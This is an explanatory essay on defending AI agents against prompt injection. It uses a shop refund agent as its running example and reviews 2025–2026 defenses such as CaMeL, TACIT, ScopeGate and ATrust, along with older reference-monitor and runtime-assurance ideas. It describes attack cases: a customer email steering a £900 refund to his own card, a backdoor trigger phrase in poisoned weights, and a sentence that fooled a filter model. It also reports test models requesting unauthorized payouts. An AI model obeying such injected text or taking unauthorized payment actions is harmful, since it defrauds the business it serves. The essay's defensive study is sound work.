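Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the SYSX directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the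 write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers sometimes had good reasons to ask for that. It could have rejected the name (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX.

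He blames the compiler's lack of any way to keep apart its two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. Tymshare's first repair was a new command that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which authority to use for each file. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some needed authority over things that weren't files.

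Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. Under this scheme, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing a file name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it, so he can't pass one to the compiler.

The phone-case email works in much the same way as the customer's trick. Its author can't call the refund tool himself, so he supplies a card number and relies on the agent's authority to pay it. If the refund tool accepted only a reference to "the card used for this order", which the runtime creates from the order record, the agent would have no means of paying a card number from the email.

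Agent software often has the same weakness as the compiler. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a call are allowed. They may reject an amount that isn't a number, but an attacker's account number would pass because its format is valid. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit doesn't cover any that Stripe might make on its own servers.

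### "Inherently confusable"

David C suggests that developers view prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion instead of waiting for a fix.

The compiler shows why this might be so. Its programmers could attach one authority to the line that wrote statistics and another to the line that wrote debugging output. A prompt doesn't separate the shop's wishes from the customer's in this way. The shop could ask the model to label each call with the party who authorized it, which would be a kind of hat, but an email that can change the amount can probably change the label too.

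He concludes that designers should assume a malicious email can do anything the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the simplest version of the shop's agent, that means anyone with an email account can use the refund tool. He therefore wants designers to concentrate more on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that limits the system's actions, than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

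His claim is about the model, not the whole system. The phone-case email may always be able to confuse the model. But if the refund tool pays only the card on the order, and never more than £100, the confused model can't send £900 to a stranger's card, though it can still waste £12 refunding a phone case that has nothing wrong with it.

### What the 2026 papers assume

In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the honest-deputy assumption most directly. They call the agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it doesn't set out to violate its user's goals but may mistake malicious text for an instruction. They trust the user and distrust outside sources such as web pages, databases and tools. Their defense tries to find the words that led to a tool call, then checks whether whoever supplied them had enough authority for that call.

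These assumptions fit a personal assistant better than a shop. An assistant's user wants it to work properly, but the shop's customers include the man with the phone case, and counting customers as users would mean trusting him. The shop would instead have to treat customers' emails as an outside source and decide how much authority each customer has. The defense also wouldn't catch the agent mixing up orders 4471 and 4417, because no malicious instruction caused that mistake.

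Mellafe Zuvic makes the second assumption. The runtime and the tools are inside the trust boundary, and the model is outside it, as an "untrusted parser and planner". A parser is a program that turns text into a structured form, as the model does when it turns a complaint into a refund call. The attacker can write text but can't change the runtime, the tools or the policy. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that injection will sometimes succeed and studies only what the runtime does next.

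A check on the call works the same way whatever caused a bad call. Someone might have tampered with the model's training so that a secret phrase triggers a payment to a criminal's account, and nobody knows how to detect such tampering reliably. The check would refuse that payment just as it would refuse one caused by an email. The shop can also replace its model without repeating the whole argument for the £100 limit.

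The second is a strict rule that no part of the policy can come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the shop used a language model to compile its list of permitted cards, a malicious email could get a card onto the list, and the check would then approve the theft.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the model that runs the agent, which an outside company hosts, as "potentially byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a part that may fail in any way, including by lying. The paper explicitly includes a model that cooperates fully with an attacker.

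They also list a second language model among their trusted components. It runs locally and processes secret files that the hosted model must never receive. They trust it with secrets but not with actions, so it has no tools, and the surrounding software hides its answers from the hosted model. A shop could similarly let a small model on its own computer handle card details, but it would still have to make sure that the model kept no record of one customer's details when processing the next customer's email.

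Odersky and colleagues consider the objection that treating agents as adversaries is too restrictive, since the best models already resist many attacks. They reply that injection still succeeds in practice. They also expect businesses to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and think simple mistakes will then very likely lead to serious vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for checks outside the model, but because it is about mistakes, it supports the second assumption as much as the third.

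*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a clearer reason to make the third. It assumes nothing about how the model will behave and treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. An operating system has to handle any request a hostile program sends it, and the paper applies the same requirement to the software around a model. *Right to History* (2026) also assumes that an agent may produce arbitrary output.

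| Paper | Assumption about the model | What the design relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Honest but vulnerable | The user, and a detector that traces each call to its cause |
| Mellafe Zuvic | Untrusted parser and planner | The runtime, the tools and a policy that no model wrote |
| Odersky and colleagues | The hosted model may be fully hostile | A compiler, a code library, the software that runs the checked code and an optional local model |
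| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | None, and it may attack the checks | The operating system, isolation, the policy and the code that enforces it |
| *Right to History* | It may produce arbitrary output | A small core program that checks and logs actions |

The second and third assumptions lead to the same £100 check in the refund tool, but they differ in how hard an engineer has to think about it. If she expects occasional bad proposals, she might test it with £900 and £100.01. If she expects an attacker, she also tries a negative amount, an amount that isn't a number, and nine refunds in a row. Mellafe Zuvic reports that an early version of the paper's own check let through a "not a number" value because it didn't count as exceeding the limit.

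A bigger difference is in the replies to customers, which the check that Mellafe Zuvic proposes doesn't limit. A hostile model could follow every refund rule and still tell customers to send their card details to a thief. An engineer who makes the third assumption has to find a way to limit the replies too, or stop the agent from writing freely.

### Trusted weights and untrusted output

In their survey *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the system prompt in the trusted computing base. In the same section, they call the model an "untrusted code generator" and say its output must be validated before anything runs it. These positions seem to contradict each other if "trusted" means relied on.

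They may be describing two different properties. The first is whether the weights are the ones the AI company released, and the second is whether the model produces the right output for a particular prompt. An attacker can replace the model file with a poisoned copy, but he can also cause a wrong output with an email, without changing any weights. The survey lists people who poison a stored model among its attackers, which is a reason to protect the weights even though the survey doesn't treat the output as reliable.

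That explains the wording, but it doesn't show that the weights belong in the trusted computing base. The survey defines the base as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. Suppose a thief replaces the shop's model with a poisoned one. If the refund tool refuses every amount over £100, the limit still holds, so the weights are outside the base for that rule. But no code checks the agent's advice about cracked kettles, so a poisoned model could get a customer hurt, which puts the weights inside the base for the rule that replies must be safe.

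So the survey's two statements can both be true of one system, but only if they apply to different rules. The shop relies on the weights for a rule unless the checks enforce that rule whatever the model outputs. An engineer would do better to write down a trusted computing base for each rule than to give the model a single label.

Two other papers appear to conflict in a similar way, but one describes what people have built and the other says what designers should do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, write that in many agents the model "becomes a central part of the TCB" (trusted computing base). They consider this a problem, and think it may be impossible to build provable defenses on a component that refuses unauthorized requests only most of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that designers must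 treat the model as untrusted.

Using a model as one of the checks can put a model back in the trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026) uses language models to screen the text that reaches an agent and to validate its actions. It counts these models as part of its trusted computing base, because their decisions directly affect what the agent receives and may do, and it makes reducing that reliance a priority. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts language models and other classifiers outside the base, but allows some policy decisions to depend on them. *AgentKernel*'s description is more accurate. If the shop pays a refund because a classifier wrongly labeled it harmless, the shop relied on the classifier, even if the design places the classifier outside the base.

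### The lowest level in the prompt

An engineer who assumes the agent is an honest deputy still has to decide how much authority it should have at any moment. David C passes on a rule for deciding this, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text, and she can write it as a formula.

Give each source of text an integrity level, which stands for how much authority it has: 2 for the operator (the shop), 1 for a customer asking about her own order, and 0 for a stranger. If a prompt contains n pieces of text with levels i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, then

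output level = min(i₁, i₂, …, iₙ)

The runtime carries out a tool call only if the output level is at least the level that the call requires.

This is a version of Biba's 1977 low-water-mark policy. Under that policy, a program starts at some integrity level and drops to the level of the least reliable data it reads. It can then change data and start other programs only at or below its new level. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to tool calls, so a model that has read untrusted data may not authorize an action that requires high integrity.

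Suppose the shop decides that a refund within its policy requires level 1 and that a change to the policy requires level 2:

| Text in the prompt | Output level | Refund within policy | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The instructions and a customer's email | min(2, 1) = 1 | Allowed | Refused |
| The instructions, a customer's email and a stranger's email | min(2, 1, 0) = 0 | Refused | Refused |

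The phone-case email belongs in the second row. Its author is a real customer, so his level is 1, but a £900 limit would change the policy, and the runtime blocks it even if the model has followed all his instructions.

The third row shows the drawback. Suppose the runtime puts the whole morning's email into one prompt, and one message is from a stranger asking when the shop opens. The output level drops to 0, and the agent can't refund anyone. This happens even though the stranger meant no harm and wrote no instruction, so an attacker could disable refunds every morning by emailing a greeting.

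The level can't recover while that text is in the prompt. Under Biba's policy, too, a program's level can only fall until somebody restarts the program. The shop can limit the damage by starting a fresh prompt for each email, but some honest customers would still have trouble. One might forward the courier's apology for dropping her parcel, which would put a stranger's text in the prompt, and another might write from an address the shop doesn't recognize.

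Memory can also bring the problem back. If the runtime saves a summary of the stranger's email and adds it to later prompts, the summary should stay at level 0. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives stored text the lowest authority of anything that went into it, and only the owner can raise that authority. Without this rule, a stranger could raise the authority of his words just by having the agent summarize them.

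The rule is this blunt because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt affected the output. *Kairos* (2026) calls tracking individual values through a language model an open problem, and notes that labeling everything in an agent's context taints much of what the agent produces. Gao and colleagues address part of this problem by trying to find the words that caused a call, so that a harmless "Hello" wouldn't count. In their tests, the method caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the rest. If the shop used this method, it would rely on the detector, and missed calls would go through unless something else stopped them.

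Another way to reduce this drawback is to use two models, as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes. One model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools. The stranger's question about opening hours would then lower only the second model's level.

A single number also hides a difference between customers. The woman with the cracked kettle and her sister are both at level 1, but neither should be able to get a refund on the other's order. The shop can fix this by replacing each number with the set of actions that the person may request, then keeping only the actions that everyone whose text is in the prompt may request:

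{refund 4471} ∩ {refund 4417} = ∅

With both sisters' emails in the prompt, the agent can refund neither order. *Kairos* combines integrity labels in the same general way, by taking the highest level that is no higher than any of them. The sets also prevent a mistake that numeric labels would allow. If only the first sister has written and the model confuses the two order numbers, the runtime refuses to refund order 4417 because her email gives the agent no authority over it.

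The shop still has to decide what a customer may do. Under the rule, allowing refunds at level 1 means accepting that any customer who can mislead the model can refund his own order, up to £100, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The shop should therefore allow a refund at level 1 only if it would be willing to let customers issue that refund themselves with a button on its website. It might accept this for a £12 phone case, but if it wouldn't for a £95 coat, it should require level 2 for the coat and have a staff member approve the refund.

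Biba's policy also gives the program a level of its own before it reads anything. An engineer who assumes an honest deputy can start the model at 2 and let its level drop when it reads other people's text. If she assumes the model may be hostile, she has to start it at 0. Its output then has no authority even when the prompt contains only the shop's instructions, and a fresh prompt doesn't raise its level. The agent could still draft refunds, but the authority to pay them would have to come from another source, such as a staff member who has looked at the order herself.

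## How can software limit a model it does not trust?

The shop can let the model propose refunds and leave the decision to an external check, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action under a policy the model can't change. Operating systems have long needed checks of this kind because they run programs that nobody has vouched for.

### Anderson's three requirements

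Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) addressed this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. Any user might write a program to read files above their clearance. Anderson recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

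The list can be a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. In the agent's row, the shop would write "read" under the order database and "pay up to £100 to the card on the order" under the refund tool. It would leave the space under the refund tool's settings blank.

Anderson required the hardware and software that enforce the list to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

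A Honeywell computer of the time failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III could itself be considered the check, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

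The shop could easily make the first of these mistakes. Suppose its developers put the £100 limit in the refund tool and later give the agent a general tool for sending requests to websites. If the agent can also read the payment processor's password, it can order a £900 payment without calling the refund tool. The code for the limit is still correct, but it never checks this payment. The developers should keep the password where only the refund tool can read it.

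Anderson wanted the check to be small because testing alone can't show that it works. He wrote that if a team of testers tries to break into a system and fails, its security is still unknown.

### Why the model can't set its own limits

Protecting a check from tampering means protecting its policy as well as its code. Suppose the refund tool rejects a £900 refund, but the runtime lets the agent ask a second model to raise the limit if the customer has a good reason. The stranger who wrote the phone-case email can supply a reason in it. If the second model then raises the limit to £900, the refund tool checks the new request and pays it, so the stranger has changed the result without changing the tool's code.

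Mellafe Zuvic, whose design takes no part of its policy from a model's output, calls arrangements like this circular.

Odersky and colleagues are less strict. They let agents help write the descriptions of the tools and permissions that another agent will use, because people review the descriptions before that agent starts. This seems reasonable for the shop too. A model could draft the ten lines that enforce the £100 limit, provided that a developer reads all ten and the agent can't alter them later. Accepting a thousand lines that nobody has read would be much riskier.

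Some agents also write new tools for themselves. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for such agents, based on the rule that an agent "may change what it can ask for" but not what it is authorized to affect. If the shop's agent wrote itself a "large refund" tool, the tool would appear on its menu, but a £900 payment would still need a permission that the agent doesn't have.

### A £4,000 refund to a new card

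Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It receives the name of the tool, the values in the call and some information from the runtime, and no model takes part in its decision. Suppose an email gets the model to request a £4,000 refund to a new card. ScopeGate asks these questions in order and refuses the call at the first "no":

1. Is the tool in the policy? The refund tool is, so the procedure continues. It would stop here for a tool that the agent had invented.
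2. Is each restricted value on its list of allowed values? The new card isn't, so ScopeGate refuses the call.
3. Is the amount a finite number from zero up to the limit? ScopeGate never gets this far with the new card. If the request had named the right card, it would fail here, because £4,000 is over £100.
4. Has the runtime supplied an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment system recognize a repeated request?

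In symbols, with a for the amount:

allow = (tool listed) ∧ (card allowed) ∧ (0 ≤ a ≤ 100) ∧ (key present)

If the check itself hits an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

The shop would have to adapt two of these steps. ScopeGate compares the card with a fixed list, but the right card depends on the order. A list of every card that customers have used would let the agent refund the kettle to the phone-case customer's card. The check should instead compare the card in the call with the card recorded for that order.

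The other step is setting the key, because ScopeGate checks only that a key is present. To stop a customer from claiming £35 twice for one kettle, the runtime would have to give both requests the same key, perhaps based on the order number, and the payment processor would have to reject the repeat. If the runtime made a new key for each email, both refunds would go through. ScopeGate also checks each call separately, so it doesn't add up a customer's refunds.

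Mellafe Zuvic's audit followed each call through the public source code of three agent toolkits and found no check of this kind switched on by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool named in the model's output and run it with the values the model supplies. The Stripe toolkit likewise forwards the model's choice of amount and customer.

To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant with real LangChain tools and a fixed model output containing a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. With ScopeGate in front of the tool, the same call was blocked before the tool ran because the attacker's account was not on the list of allowed accounts.

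| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past it, such as misspelled tool names, invisible characters and strange amounts | Allowed none |
| 40 attempts by a language model that received the reason for each refusal | Allowed none of the 29 unauthorized calls; nine others were malformed and two were harmless |
| Three models in a simulated payment agent, ten trials each | Every model requested an unauthorized payout every time, and ScopeGate refused them all |
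| Ten harmless requests | Refused none |

These results come from one independent researcher, who designed both the check and the attacks on it, and the payments were simulated. Ten harmless requests are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses such requests. A check that refused a quarter of them would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros don't prove that no bypass exists. The procedure itself is better evidence. It is about twenty lines long in outline, so a developer can read all of it.

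A check like this matters more if the shop rents a cheap model. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper ones, suited to high-volume work, attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the companies' best models.

### Planning before reading

Software that checks each call separately can miss a harmful combination of calls. Suppose an email gets the agent to look up another customer's order and copy that customer's address into a reply. The shop might allow lookups and replies, so neither call looks wrong by itself.

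CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, controls the order of the steps and where information can go. Like *Language-Based Agent Control*, it splits the work between a planning model and a reading model that has no tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, class CaMeL as a "code-then-execute" design, because the planning model writes its plan as a program. For the shop, the program might be:

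```
claim = reader("find the order number, amount and card", email)
order = look_up(claim.order_number)
refund(order, claim.amount, claim.card)
```

The planning model writes these lines before either model receives the email, so the email can't add a fourth line that looks up another customer. But it can still change the values. The phone-case email would set the amount to £900 and the card to the one ending in 0077, and the last line would request that refund.

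Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same gap in an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can change the email's contents, although it can't make the assistant write to anyone else.

CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, using an interpreter, which is software that runs the program one line at a time. At the refund line, the record shows that the card came from the email, so a policy can block the call. If the planning model had written `order.card` instead, the card would have come from the order database and the policy could allow the call.

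In most descriptions of CaMeL, the trusted instructions come from the user. The shop would have to use its own standing instructions instead, because it can't trust users like the man with the phone case.

### How much work does CaMeL still get done?

CaMeL's published results, which Odersky and colleagues reprint beside their own, come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL's completion rate ranged from 62.5% on banking tasks to 81.4% on office tasks, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks and about half of the tasks in each of the other groups.

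Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, ran CaMeL themselves and got worse results. They also used AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside text often contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. These are their results with GPT-4o, a fairly old model, as the agent:

| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
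|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 49.3% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. CaMeL's zeros on AgentDyn are less impressive than they look, because an agent that did nothing would get the same scores.

Zhang and Lu were comparing CaMeL with their own defense, so other researchers should repeat the test. But the result has a plausible explanation. Suppose a courier's website tells the shop's agent to request a return code before it reports a damaged parcel. A person would do so, but CaMeL's planning model wrote its program before the agent read the website, so the program has no step for requesting a code. Adding one later would be unsafe, because the interpreter treats all outside text alike, whether it is a courier's helpful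 instruction or a thief's malicious one.

### Letting a compiler refuse

Odersky and colleagues put the limits into a programming language. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing short programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each program before any of it runs.

The compiler works with types, which describe what a value is and how a program may use it. Most languages have types for numbers and text. In this version of Scala, a function's type also lists the capabilities the function can use, such as one for writing to a particular file or contacting a particular website. A function whose type lists no capabilities is called pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't send anything anywhere.

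Suppose the shop wants the agent to print a delivery label without letting the rented model receive the customer's address. TACIT puts the address in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions. The agent's program can apply a function that turns the address into a label, and the label is also wrapped. If the function also sent the address to a website, its type would list the network connection and the compiler would reject the whole program. When the program prints the label, the person at the shop's computer can read it, but the model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

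CaMeL tracks data while a program runs, whereas TACIT checks the code before it runs. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL's method fails when a value enters the agent's conversation as ordinary text, because the record of its source doesn't go with it. TACIT avoids this by keeping the wrapped text out of the conversation.

To test this, they gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets and ran each of two models through 131 trials. Some trials hid malicious text in the files, and in others the user openly asked for the secrets or posed as an administrator. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven.

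Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. MiniMax M2.5 completed 77.5% of the retail tasks in a later version of *τ-bench* by writing programs and 75.1% with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, it fixed slightly fewer by writing programs (41.7%) than with tool calls (43.3%).

TACIT relies on much more code than ScopeGate's short procedure. The shop would have to trust the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled program and a library of about 1,000 lines. The core of the type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted language the agents use needs a further argument. Programmers can also mark a piece of library code as safe by hand, and the compiler accepts it without checking. This is a weakness by Anderson's standard of complete analysis.

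The shop's developers would enforce the £100 limit with an ordinary check inside the library's refund function, because the types wouldn't enforce it by themselves. TACIT's library similarly refuses file names outside the permitted folder. The compiler also can't detect that the agent has confused order 4471 with order 4417, because a program that refunds the wrong sister is still valid Scala.

### A model that decides what to admit

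ATrust, the defense that did best in Zhang and Lu's table, uses a small language model instead of a fixed policy. This model, trained for the purpose, splits the result of each tool call into pieces and labels each piece as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust adds the related pieces to a store of trusted information, which guides the agent's next step and helps the small model label the next result. Zhang and Lu call the edge of this store a trust boundary, though it separates pieces of text rather than parts of a system with different privileges.

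This makes ATrust much more flexible than CaMeL. The courier's instruction to request a return code is related to the task, so ATrust can let it through. An advertisement on the same page is unrelated, so ATrust leaves it out even though it is harmless. Zhang and Lu think removing such clutter helps the agent, which may explain why it completed more tasks with ATrust than with no defense.

The drawback is that the small model reads the attacker's text when it decides what to trust. Zhang and Lu tested this by adding one sentence to each attack on AgentDyn, claiming that all the information sources that followed were trusted and useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacks' success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. An automated attacker that kept rewording its messages reached 8.3%. With no defense, the original attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time.

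A larger model wouldn't necessarily fix this. When Zhang and Lu replaced their model of about four billion parameters with one that has 480 billion but no special training, 35.1% of attacks succeeded.

The attack in the shop would be harder for ATrust to stop than the ones in these tests. Zhang and Lu assume that the user is honest and that the attack comes from somewhere else, with a goal unrelated to the user's. But the phone-case email comes from the customer himself, and a sentence about which card to refund is clearly related to a refund, so the small model could label it correctly and still let it through.

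ATrust doesn't meet Anderson's requirements, since outsiders can influence its decisions and nobody can test it completely. It could still be useful in front of a check that meets them. If ATrust removed most malicious text and the refund tool refused any refund over £100, a mistake by ATrust couldn't cause a refund above that limit.

### What the shop gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The shop can't apply this fully, because a customer's complaint is supposed to trigger a refund. It can restrict how the complaint does so. Five of their designs would work like this in the shop, alongside the program-writing design that CaMeL uses:

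| Design | In the shop | What the shop loses | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "refund this order" or "pass to staff", and never receives the results | Help with requests that aren't on the menu | Get the model to pick the wrong item |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its steps before it receives the email | The ability to add a step when something unexpected comes up | Change the amount or card used in a step |
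| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only "damaged" or "not damaged" | Details that don't fit the two answers | Get a false "damaged" for its own order |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the email, and the planning model handles its answers without seeing them | Plans that respond to what the customer wrote | Distort the answers, including a draft reply |
| Context minimization | The runtime deletes the email before the model writes the reply | Replies that address the customer's own words | Influence the lookup made before the deletion |

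In one example of context minimization, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to get a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the text meant to get the discount is no longer in the prompt when the chatbot writes the quote.

They also consider a furniture shop's customer service agent, which is very similar to this shop's. One design acts on a message only if it is similar enough to a request on an approved list, so it blocks honest requests that the developers didn't think of. A looser design uses a model to decide whether a message is about furniture at all, but an attacker can get past that by asking about a sofa and something else in the same message.

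The £100 check makes the agent only slightly less useful to the shop, because it refuses only refunds that the shop never wanted to pay. The designs in the table restrict how the agent works as well as what it can do, so they also prevent some good outcomes. A shop with three or four kinds of request may hardly notice, but a personal assistant that has to handle anything its owner asks would lose much more of its usefulness.

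So the shop should first put the card and amount checks in the refund tool. It could then add an action selector for refunds and have staff handle messages that don't fit the menu.

### What the checks don't control

Before a runtime like Agent libOS carries out an action, it checks that the agent has permission, that the action stays within any limits the operator has set for the current task, and that the budget covers it. Where the policy calls for it, a person must also approve the action, but approval can't make up for a missing permission. Zhang reports rates of 0 out of 119 for both unauthorized effects and wrongful refusals. A refusal shows only that the runtime blocked one particular action. Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime stops malicious text from changing the model's plan, or stops a trusted recipient from passing information on.

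Text shown to a person is the biggest gap. If the agent tells a customer that her cracked kettle is safe to use, a refund check won't catch the error. In a milder case from TACIT's AgentDojo tests, a user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, so the attacker's recommendation reached the user. The policy allowed this because hotel reviews are public.

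A check also can't prevent harm from actions that the policy permits. The phone-case customer can still get £12 for a case with nothing wrong with it, and the wrong sister can still get £35. Some of these mistakes are hard to undo. If the shop's computer crashes just after it sends a refund, the runtime may have no record of whether the payment went through. Agent libOS marks such an action as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat it. This avoids a second payment, but someone still has to find out whether the first one went through.

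The policy may be wrong. If a staff member types £1,000 instead of £100 as the refund limit, the check will allow every £900 refund the model attempts. A policy can also be too strict. Suppose a customer has closed the card she used for her order, and the refund tool can only send money to that card. Even if she explains the problem perfectly in an email, the model can't change the policy, so she will have to wait for a member of staff.

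## How does safety engineering handle a component it cannot verify?

When the refund tool blocks a payment, the money stays where it is until somebody decides what to do, but an aircraft keeps moving in the meantime. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

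*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes runtime assurance, in which a simple mechanism monitors a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when it is about to cause an accident. The controller can be a pilot, a neural network or very complicated software. The mechanism works the same way for all of them, so engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again when the controller changes. This would suit a business that might switch to a different language model.

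### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, is a well-known form of runtime assurance. It has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

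In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs for sorting a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast one runs behind a small piece of verified code that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The code then checks that the list is in order, which takes little time. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

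Steering commands often can't be checked in this way, because nobody can say in advance which command is correct. Sha's monitor does an easier check, whether the aircraft would still be stable after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without checking that they are correct. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one adapted from the 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the old one can handle.

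Engineers could instead build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on Sha's 2001 article, gives a simple model of why this may disappoint:

reliability = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the software's complexity, t is the running time, E is the development effort, and k is a constant. If kCt is 1 and E is 10, a single version works 90% of the time. If three teams each get a third of the effort, each version works only 74% of the time, and a majority vote is right about 83% of the time, even if the versions' bugs are unrelated. Sha concludes that reliability comes more from a simple core that performs the critical functions than from many versions.

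### How early must the monitor switch?

A monitor that waits for the system to break a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states, in which the system is not breaking a limit, from safe states, from which it can also keep from breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in a safe state because no brakes could stop it in time.

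Suppose the car is a distance d from the wall and moving at speed v. Its brakes slow it at a rate a, and they take a time τ to come on. The monitor must keep

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes come on, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 20 meters per second, with a one-second delay and brakes that slow the car by 8 meters per second each second, the car needs 20 + 25 = 45 meters to stop. If the wall is 50 meters away, the complex controller can keep driving. At 22 meters per second the car needs about 52 meters, so the monitor should already have braked.

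In general, the monitor predicts the state each command would lead to before the command takes effect. It lets the command through only if the fallback could take over from that state, stay within every limit, and reach a state the system can remain in, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from the model used for prediction.

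Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work despite all the faults the engineers have assumed could happen. Canadian nuclear regulation addresses the first property by requiring a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* explains. For the shop, this means the agent shouldn't keep the records its monitor relies on.

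### Two hundred refunds of £90

Suppose a customer finds wording that gets the agent to accept any complaint, and posts it on a discount forum. Within an hour, 200 customers use it to claim £90 each for goods that arrived in perfect condition. Every refund is under £100 and goes to the card used for the order, so the refund tool pays them all:

200 × £90 = £18,000

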